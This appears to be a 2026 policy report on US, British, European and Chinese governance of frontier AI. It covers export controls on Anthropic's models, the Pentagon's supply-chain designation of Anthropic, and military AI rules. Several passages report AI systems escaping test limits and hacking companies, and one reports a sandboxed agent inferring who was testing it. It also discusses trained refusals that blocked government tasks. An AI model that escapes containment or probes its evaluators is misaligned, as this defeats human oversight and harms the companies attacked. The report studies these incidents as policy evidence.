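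Hoefer describes two ways to decide when a model needs controlling. Officials can ask how much it adds to what an adversary can already do, or they can act whenever it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence depends on the first approach, since other models could find the same flaws. The case for the second approach is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. The second approach is also easier to apply, because officials do not need to know what every other model can do. But it gives them very wide discretion, because nearly every frontier model has some ability that they could call dangerous.

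The government would also have some procedural advantages in court. Judges are often reluctant to second-guess officials about threats from foreign intelligence services. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary law on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible", but he wrote on 15 June, before the text of the letter was public, and even then he doubted that remote use was an export. Judging by the published arguments, the government would have a fair chance of defending an order limited to the weights, or to answers that help with specific controlled items. The order it issued looks considerably harder to defend. The emergency may have justified a short pause while experts examined the jailbreak, but it does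 not explain why Commerce gave Anthropic so little evidence or set no standard that other developers could follow.

### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, brought the first test of these arguments when it sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) says the company accused the government of exceeding its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. Anthropic did not join the case.

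Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, its lawyers confirmed on 31 July in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether access to a model is an export.

If Legion had continued the case, the government would probably have argued that the court had nothing left to decide. *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, records that the government made this argument in a case about computer files for 3-D printed guns, after the agency concerned stopped regulating their export. Legion could have replied that Lutnick had kept the right to bring the controls back. A future case may also end without a ruling, because a developer that has lost its main product will usually settle long before a court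 can reach one.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also sent Lutnick twelve questions, listed in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They requested the technical evidence and asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether Commerce had held all of them to the same standard, and who could decide to restore access. They wanted answers by 26 June and offered to hear secret evidence in a classified meeting.

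Kessler's testimony in July answered some of this, mostly by defending the department's discretion. When asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he said companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was referring to companies that do not follow Executive Order 14409, which Trump had presented as voluntary. An untested legal power can still influence developers because few would want to test it first.

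Commerce could make the power more predictable without new legislation. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could use an existing temporary category on the control list and publish the technical features that make a model subject to control. All developers would then face the same rule. Kessler was unenthusiastic about rule-making in general, telling the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

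Congress could also create an explicit power to shut a model down. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July after an OpenAI model hacked a technology company during testing, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Lieu had also signed the letter to Lutnick. Anthropic might not oppose every such law, since it said in its reply to the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

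### Why open-weight models are harder to control

A developer keeps control of a hosted model after release because the model runs only on the developer's computers or those of a partner cloud company. Officials therefore need to persuade or compel only a few firms. They can also reverse a mistake, as they did when Fable 5 came back after 18 days.

The government cannot shut off an open-weight model in the same way, since an order to the developer does not affect copies people have already downloaded. The law largely reflects this. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that even the AI Diffusion Rule exempted open weights, because nobody could contain them after publication.

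The government might still act before an American developer publishes a model's weights. The weights would not yet be published software, and putting them online for the whole world looks much more like an export than answering a prompt does. But the free-speech objection would also be strongest then, because American courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop people from publishing. Officials would also have to know about the model in time, and a developer that had not submitted it for testing might give them no warning.

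A foreign open-weight model may have no American exporter. If a Chinese company publishes a model on a Chinese website and a criminal in another country downloads it, nothing has left the United States. American export rules cover some foreign-made goods, such as chips, but the exemption for published software would be an obstacle here too. Other laws on foreign technology entering the country might stop American companies from using a Chinese model, but they would not stop attackers abroad from using it against those companies.

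In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report. While Fable 5 was unavailable, an attacker who only wanted to find and exploit flaws of that kind could have used Kimi, and many defenders had lost a better tool. The order could have protected people only from abilities that Fable 5 had and freely available models lacked, and Anthropic says the jailbreak did not unlock those abilities.

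An order may still delay attackers when an American model is well ahead. If open-weight models take three months to match it, software companies can use those months to fix the flaws it can find, as long as they have access to the model themselves. The order of 12 June cut off their access too. The version of 26 June came much closer to meeting both needs, because it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 and kept everyone else out.

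## What rules do the agencies accept for their own AI?

American security agencies mostly write their own rules for AI, and the officials who write a rule can usually waive or change it. The main rules are in NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, and in the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons. For a time, Anthropic's contract terms also prohibited two uses that neither document bans outright. The department demanded that the company drop those terms, Anthropic refused, and two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the department's response.

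### The four pillars of NSPM-11

Trump's memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026) is organised around adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. It applies to the Department of Defense, the intelligence services and other agencies that run national security systems.

Adoption means getting the best models to staff quickly. Trump gave officials 120 days to change their purchasing procedures so that analysts and soldiers would no longer have worse models than the public. Adaptation means agencies should take commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers and fit it to their needs. They may build their own when security or mission needs make a commercial product unsuitable.

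Assurance covers whether a system works and who can interfere with it. Agencies must test their AI and make sure it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Trump defined controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. For example, an operator might notice that a model is sending a drone to the wrong place and stop it. Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. This depends mostly on training, so an agency that buys a closed commercial model needs the developer's help to steer it.

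The same pillar requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract cannot physically stop a company from switching off a model it hosts, so an agency is better protected if it runs a copy on a network the developer cannot reach.

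It is less clear how this demand applies to a model's safeguards. If a trained refusal to help with, say, a nerve agent counts as blocking use, hardly any commercial model would meet it. If it doesn't, a developer could meet the demand and still supply a model that refuses some lawful work.

Trump told agencies that, as far as the law allows, they must end contracts involving any company that repeatedly acts against the four pillars, even if it is only a subcontractor. They can end a contract for default, meaning the supplier broke its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year if the government needs the company, for example to test a model or share intelligence about threats, and must report each waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. Unlike Biden's waivers, which excused agencies from safety practices,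 these let an agency keep a supplier that the policy would otherwise exclude.

### Civil liberties

Under the fourth pillar, accountability, agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Their use of AI must be consistent with civil liberties, the Constitution and privacy law, and commanders and agency heads are responsible for ensuring this.

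These promises add little to existing law, since the surveillance they rule out was already illegal. Trump also stated that the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Someone whom an agency wrongly tracked would first have to find out about the tracking, then sue under another law.

EPIC, the privacy group that objected to the lack of guidance, also criticised the memorandum's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens". Constitutional and privacy protections cover many non-citizens too. The wording probably has little direct legal effect, because a presidential memorandum cannot take those rights away and the sentence on the Constitution is not limited to citizens. It could still do harm if officials copy it into the detailed rules that analysts follow.

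### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban such weapons but requires them to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a person to approve each shot. A commander who sends a drone to attack any enemy radar within a set area for one hour might meet the requirement by choosing the area, the time and the type of target.

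Developers must test a weapon's hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get instructions from an operator. Operators need training and clear controls, and lawyers must review the weapon.

Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development begins and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive these reviews but not the legal review. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base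 or ship against attacks too fast for people to handle.

Much less of the directive applies to a general model like Claude when it only advises people. If the model ranks possible targets and an officer approves each strike, the weapon is not autonomous under the directive's definition. But an officer who has a few seconds to consider each recommendation may exercise very little judgement.

Trump gave the defense secretary until 3 September 2026 to update the directive and told him to review it every year. No updated version appears to have been published by early December, so it is unclear what, if anything, changed. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the definitions need updating rather than replacing. A narrower definition would let more weapons avoid senior review even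 if the rest of the directive stayed the same.

### How the dispute with Anthropic began

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of Defense gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out these facts as undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

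Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. They prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company could not see the department's prompts and had no technical way to enforce these terms.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Hegseth extended the demand to all the department's AI contracts on 9 January 2026. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

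Two incidents damaged trust. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had suggested at a December meeting that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use, but Michael cited the episode as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working.

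On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the department's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, though some had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

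Agencies reacted quickly. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, sent the company stop-work orders. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and the department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael told Amodei in an email about a draft contract that "we are very close here".

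### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws that define a supply-chain risk differently, and each went to a different court.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Much the same, but also extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
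| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation struck down, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin had provisionally blocked the first designation in March, and the government appealed, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief in the other case. In August she struck down the designation under both section 3252 and the Constitution. The department's entire reasoning was in Michael's four-page memorandum, where he warned that Anthropic might use hidden "backdoors" to disable Claude during a war. By August the government had largely abandoned that argument. Anthropic had shown that it could not reach, change or shut down a model once the department had it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

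Less than a month later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk under the 2018 law. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and the department could not keep using an old version indefinitely, so he didn't need to find a secret switch. Anthropic might have good intentions, but the majority said the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

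The refused tasks are weaker evidence than they seem. Government lawyers repeatedly cited an example before Lin from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But the majority's argument about dependence has some merit. The department tests each new version of Claude before using it and can reject one that performs badly, but it would then have to keep using an ageing model or find another supplier.

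This reasoning is too broad because it applies to every developer, since all of them shape their models through training. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and the other verbs in the law, and concluded that it covers deliberately deceptive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements point to different threats.

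The courts also disagreed about free speech. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Katsas instead saw a failed contract negotiation. He noted that the department had given Anthropic a large contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the department acted only when the company rejected the "all lawful uses" term.

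That timeline is good evidence that the refusal triggered the break, but it doesn't explain everything that followed. In his memorandum, Michael counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" dealings with the press as part of the risk, although press criticism doesn't affect whether software works. Hegseth also banned contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, which went far beyond replacing a supplier. Lin ruled on that ban but the D.C. Circuit did not, so the two decisions conflict less than the headlines suggest. The D.C. Circuit also wrote that it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower law.

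For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from other business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

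### The NSA's use of Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The next day, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the proceedings. Within weeks, according to news reports, the NSA was using Mythos, although the NSA is part of the department that had just called Anthropic's products a significant risk.

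The department had given its offices until the start of September to remove those products, so some use was still permitted. But officials normally use such a period to phase out existing products, and Mythos was new. The NSA may have had an undisclosed exemption. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

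The department could answer that the uses differ. If Mythos refuses to look for a flaw in a piece of software, an analyst can try another tool, but if a model stops working during an air strike, people may die. That difference would justify excluding Claude from some military systems, but it is hard to reconcile with a designation that covers all of them, or with the finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The NSA's use of Mythos suggests that officials did not really expect Anthropic to sabotage its models, but it doesn't show whether they trusted the company to keep supplying them.

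### The contracts other developers signed

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department hours after the break with Anthropic. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the department's demands. OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. His description is not strong evidence about the contract, because he was writing about a competitor at a very bad time for his own company.

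In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks. The White House fact sheet that mentions the agreements does not name the companies or give the terms. Hegseth's January order makes it likely that the contracts allow any lawful use. A developer may still have negotiated technical safeguards or a right to be consulted, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the contracts. The agreements show that the department could find other suppliers, which strengthened its position in the negotiations but weakened its case for punishing Anthropic.

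### Who should decide what is lawful?

The department argues that voters choose the president, the president appoints the defense secretary, and a company that nobody elected should not overrule them on how to fight a war. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, objects to a supplier embedding itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". An officer in combat also cannot stop to ask a company's lawyers whether an attack counts as "lethal autonomous warfare", and Michael's account of the December meeting suggests that such calls were at least under discussion. The department also considered Anthropic's limits unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered both subjects.

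Critics reply that the law leaves gaps on both. An agency usually needs a court's approval to demand Americans' private communications, but it can buy a lot of data about them from commercial brokers without a warrant. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden published in January 2024, the NSA's director acknowledged that the agency bought some records of Americans' internet traffic. Nobody has time to read millions of such records, but a capable AI model could combine them with location data and public posts to describe the friends, beliefs and movements of a very large number of people. Each purchase would still be legal. Civil-liberties groups supported Anthropic in court, including in the ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

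No American statute specifically requires a human to approve a lethal attack. The laws of war apply to every weapon, so a commander must still distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm to civilians. The more detailed safeguards are in Directive 3000.09, which the department wrote and can rewrite. A promise that existing policy covers the danger is less reassuring because the president has ordered a new version of that policy, which nobody outside has seen.

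Both sides are partly right, and the designation wasn't necessary to settle their disagreement. The department is entitled to buy from a company that accepts its terms, as Lin agreed, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. Switching suppliers would have kept military decisions with the government and let Anthropic decline work it considered dangerous. The designation added a penalty for declining, which may discourage other suppliers from telling the department that a product isn't ready for a particular use. Military buyers need to hear such warnings, and Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly a warning of that kind.

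The critics' case for suppliers' terms is weaker than their case about the gaps. Anthropic's limits applied only to its own models, depended on the department to honour them and stopped applying to the department's work when it changed suppliers. Companies can change their terms for commercial reasons, without a public debate. Congress could limit bulk purchases of data or require human approval of certain attacks, and those rules would bind every agency whichever model it used.

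### Britain and NATO

Britain's Ministry of Defence has more detailed public rules. In November 2024 it published the first part of Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which covers everything from office software to weapons. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance. Project teams must assess ethical, legal and safety risks, record how they will manage them, and keep the assessment current while the system is in use. More serious risks need approval from more senior people, in some cases ministers.

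The publication puts into practice five principles from the ministry's 2022 policy: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. In that policy, the ministry also rejected weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The phrase is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", and in both countries officials decide what is appropriate.

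NATO adopted six principles for its members' military AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off, which is close to controllability in NSPM-11. The memorandum's list of qualities has no direct equivalent of explainability. In 2022 NATO set up a review board for data and AI to help turn the principles into a certification standard, but the board cannot approve or stop a member's weapon.

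| | American autonomous weapons | British defence AI | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs off | Three senior officials, twice, unless the weapon is exempt or has a waiver | Officials at a level that depends on the risk, up to ministers | Each member state, for its own systems |
| What they must document | Test results, legal review and evidence that the weapon meets the directive | Ethical, legal and safety risks, and how the team will manage them | No common file; the principles call for traceability |
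| What is public | The 2023 directive, but few details of reviews | The main rules, but generally not the project assessments | The principles and summaries of the AI strategy |

The British system covers more than the American senior review, which applies only to certain weapons. In Britain, even an AI tool that only advises a commander needs an ethical risk assessment. The system's weakness is that the ministry assesses its own projects under rules that it can amend without asking Parliament. Because those rules are published, a member of Parliament can at least ask whether a named project has an assessment and who approved it. It is harder for outsiders to show that a member state has broken NATO's principles, because they set no deadline or level of approval.

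## How do other governments divide the work between security agencies and civilian regulators?

Britain, the European Union, China, South Korea and Japan mostly leave commercial AI to civilian bodies, while their armed forces and intelligence services follow separate rules. They differ most in whether anyone can keep a dangerous model off the market. The European Commission and China's internet regulator can, but Britain's AI Security Institute cannot, even though it has more experience testing frontier models than most governments do.

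| Government | Who tests capable models | Who can restrict them | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The AI Security Institute, if developers agree | Nobody has a general power to stop a release | Selected results, some methods |
| European Union | Developers, and the Commission if it chooses | The Commission | The rules and a list of the most powerful models |
| China | Developers, with checks by the internet regulator | The internet regulator | The rules and a list of registered services |
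| South Korea | Developers, with help from a state institute | The science ministry can order corrections | The rules, few results |
| Japan | Developers, with guidance from a state institute | Nobody under the AI law | Guidance on testing |

### Britain

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a broad remit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* mentions labour market changes and the concentration of unaccountable power as well as threats to international security. The trade association techUK (2024) lists AI's effects on society among the first subjects for testing.

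Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and says it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The new name may therefore have changed less inside the institute than outside it, but it made clear that other bodies would have to deal with discrimination.

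The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators deal with some of the harms AI causes, but none coordinates the work. The committee gave the government more credit for reducing risks to national security.

The institute has close ties to the security agencies. It draws on expertise from GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, assesses frontier models with the defence ministry's science laboratory, and studies criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. A former interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, according to AISI. But the institute is not part of any of these agencies, and it can recruit from AI companies and publish research more easily than an intelligence service could.

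The institute was part of the science and technology department until July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moves online safety to the culture department and the unit that screens foreign investment to the business department. The institute is now closer to the prime minister but further from the officials who handle everyday online harms. Ministers can use the investment unit's powers to block a foreign takeover of a British AI company but have no similar power to block a model's release.

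Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but cannot compel a company to share a model. If it concluded that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and the developer disagreed, it could warn the developer, ministers and allied governments, but the developer could still release the model.

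*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of powers to demand access and to halt deployment. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs another committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She wrote after OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

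The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC in December that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). His concern is reasonable, because most leading developers are American or Chinese, and one that found British rules too demanding could launch elsewhere first. But Britain lost early access to some American models in September without any such law, so relying on goodwill is risky too. Parliament could start with a modest measure, such as a duty to report serious incidents, which would give companies much less reason to stay away than a power to block releases.

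Kyle also wanted the institute to test models from every country, whether open-weight or closed. He said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the government could not discuss those results publicly but would share them with allies. The institute has published quite a lot, though, including the joint report on Kimi K3 and an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. techUK explains that the institute keeps the details of some methods confidential.

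That confidentiality is hard to maintain against the models being tested. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, researchers ran an open-source AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Despite their precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A foreign developer whose model could do the same might learn who was testing the model and what the testers were interested in.

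### The European Union and the national security exemption

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission, a civilian body, powers that neither Britain nor the United States has created by statute. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, test it directly or through independent experts, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations, but they do not need its approval to release the model.

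Article 2(3) of the Act limits this authority by preserving the member states' powers over national security and excluding AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on who uses it, so it can cover a private contractor that analyses intercepted messages for an intelligence service. It probably does not cover an army that uses AI to choose between job applicants, since recruitment is not in itself a military purpose.

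The Commission's first draft of the EU's AI Act, from 2021, excluded only military systems. The member states added an exclusion for national security when they agreed their common position in December 2022. They had a good legal argument, because the EU's founding treaty makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". They also had practical reasons. The Act requires developers and some users to document high-risk systems, register them and answer to inspectors, and an intelligence service would not want to reveal which tools it has or what those tools can find.

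In October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied even when a state ordered telecoms companies to retain or hand over data for national security. The ruling also gave governments a reason to want an explicit exemption in the AI Act, because without one a court might have applied the Act in a similar way to companies that supply intelligence services.

The word "exclusively" matters most for systems with several kinds of user. The Act's recitals, which explain how to read its articles, cover the main cases.

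| Case | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells a system only to an intelligence service, for national security | No |
| A company sells the same system to the police and an intelligence service | Yes, to the company and the police, but not to the intelligence service's use for national security |
| An intelligence service adopts a system built for the police | Not to its use for national security |
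| The police borrow a system built for the army | Yes, even if the loan is temporary |

Suppose a company sells face-recognition software to both the police and an intelligence service. The company must build and document the software to the EU AI Act's standards, so even the intelligence service may get a better-tested product. The police must follow the Act's rules on using it, including the limits on identifying people in public in real time. The intelligence service is exempt from those rules when it uses the software for national security, but its country's constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply.

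This division is harder to apply inside a single agency. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, gathers intelligence on terrorism and also conducts criminal investigations. Using an AI system to look for unknown plots would probably be exempt from the Act, but using the same system to identify a suspect for prosecution would not. The Act does not define national security, so the agency will usually be the first to decide which rules apply. Someone who would dispute that decision may never learn that the agency used AI.

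The Act could have had a narrower exemption, covering specific requirements instead of all national security uses. For example, it could have excused intelligence services from public registration but still required them to test their systems for errors and show the results to an inspector with a security clearance. It already does something like this for the police, who register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database. Member states can still impose such checks on their own services under national law.

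The **Council of Europe's AI convention**, which opened for signature in September 2024, has a similar exemption. The Council is a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention entirely. Governments also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities are consistent with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions.

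That condition makes the convention's national security exemption somewhat more demanding than Article 2(3), though it mostly repeats duties that governments already have. If an intelligence service's AI misidentified someone, that person would have a better chance of redress under the older European Convention on Human Rights, which a court enforces. In 2021 that court ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had lacked adequate safeguards.

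### France and Germany

France's AI institute is more closely tied to security officials than Britain's is. The government created INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, in January 2025. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, runs it jointly with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. INESIA brings together existing bodies, including the national cyber agency, a computer science institute and the national testing laboratory, and has no regulatory powers of its own.

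In 2025, the French government proposed spreading enforcement of the AI Act among several authorities, coordinated by its consumer-protection directorate. The officials who study security risks are therefore mostly not the ones who would order a company to change a product. This lets INESIA work with developers without threatening them, but a worrying result may have to pass through several offices before anyone can act on it.

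In Germany, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), a cyber agency under the interior ministry, does much of the technical work. It has published joint guidance with its French counterpart on AI coding assistants and on how to limit what systems built on language models can access. The government chose the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy networks, as the main authority for the AI Act.

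Germany's BSI can publicly warn about products it considers insecure. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it advised against using antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It was worried that Russia might force the company to misuse its access to customers' computers, so it did not need to show that the software contained a hidden flaw. A similar warning about an AI model would leave the model on the market but could drive away many customers, particularly public bodies. The developer could also challenge the public warning in court, as Kaspersky did without success.

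### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees AI services offered to the public. Its main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which it issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, major chatbots need the regulator's acceptance before they launch. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, calls this a government veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what those products may tell them.

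The tests used for registration are public. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document of February 2024, required companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Testers had to put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of its answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it was not supposed to answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it was. A national standard with similar tests followed in 2025.

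A Chinese company can therefore work out in advance whether it is likely to pass, but an American developer cannot, because the NSA's threshold is secret. The Chinese test, unlike the American one, mainly covers a model's output, so a model could pass it and still be very good at breaking into computers. Under the 2024 document, developers were supposed to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make malware and biological weapons, but it set no test for those abilities. The regulator publishes lists of registered services but not their scores.

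The interim measures do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A military laboratory therefore does not have to register a model it uses only internally, even though the measures have no explicit military exemption like Europe's. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, sets the rules for military networks.

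The police ministry helped to issue the interim measures, but the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service, did not. Its power over AI companies comes from broader laws, such as the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. A Chinese developer may therefore have to satisfy the internet regulator about its chatbot's answers and also secretly help an intelligence service. Western governments often cite the 2017 law as a reason to distrust Chinese models, though its existence does not show that any particular company has received a request for help.

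Chinese officials' language about loss of control became much stronger in late 2026. The interim measures had dealt mainly with content, personal data and the duties of service providers. In September 2025, a standards committee published version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a non-binding document that made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

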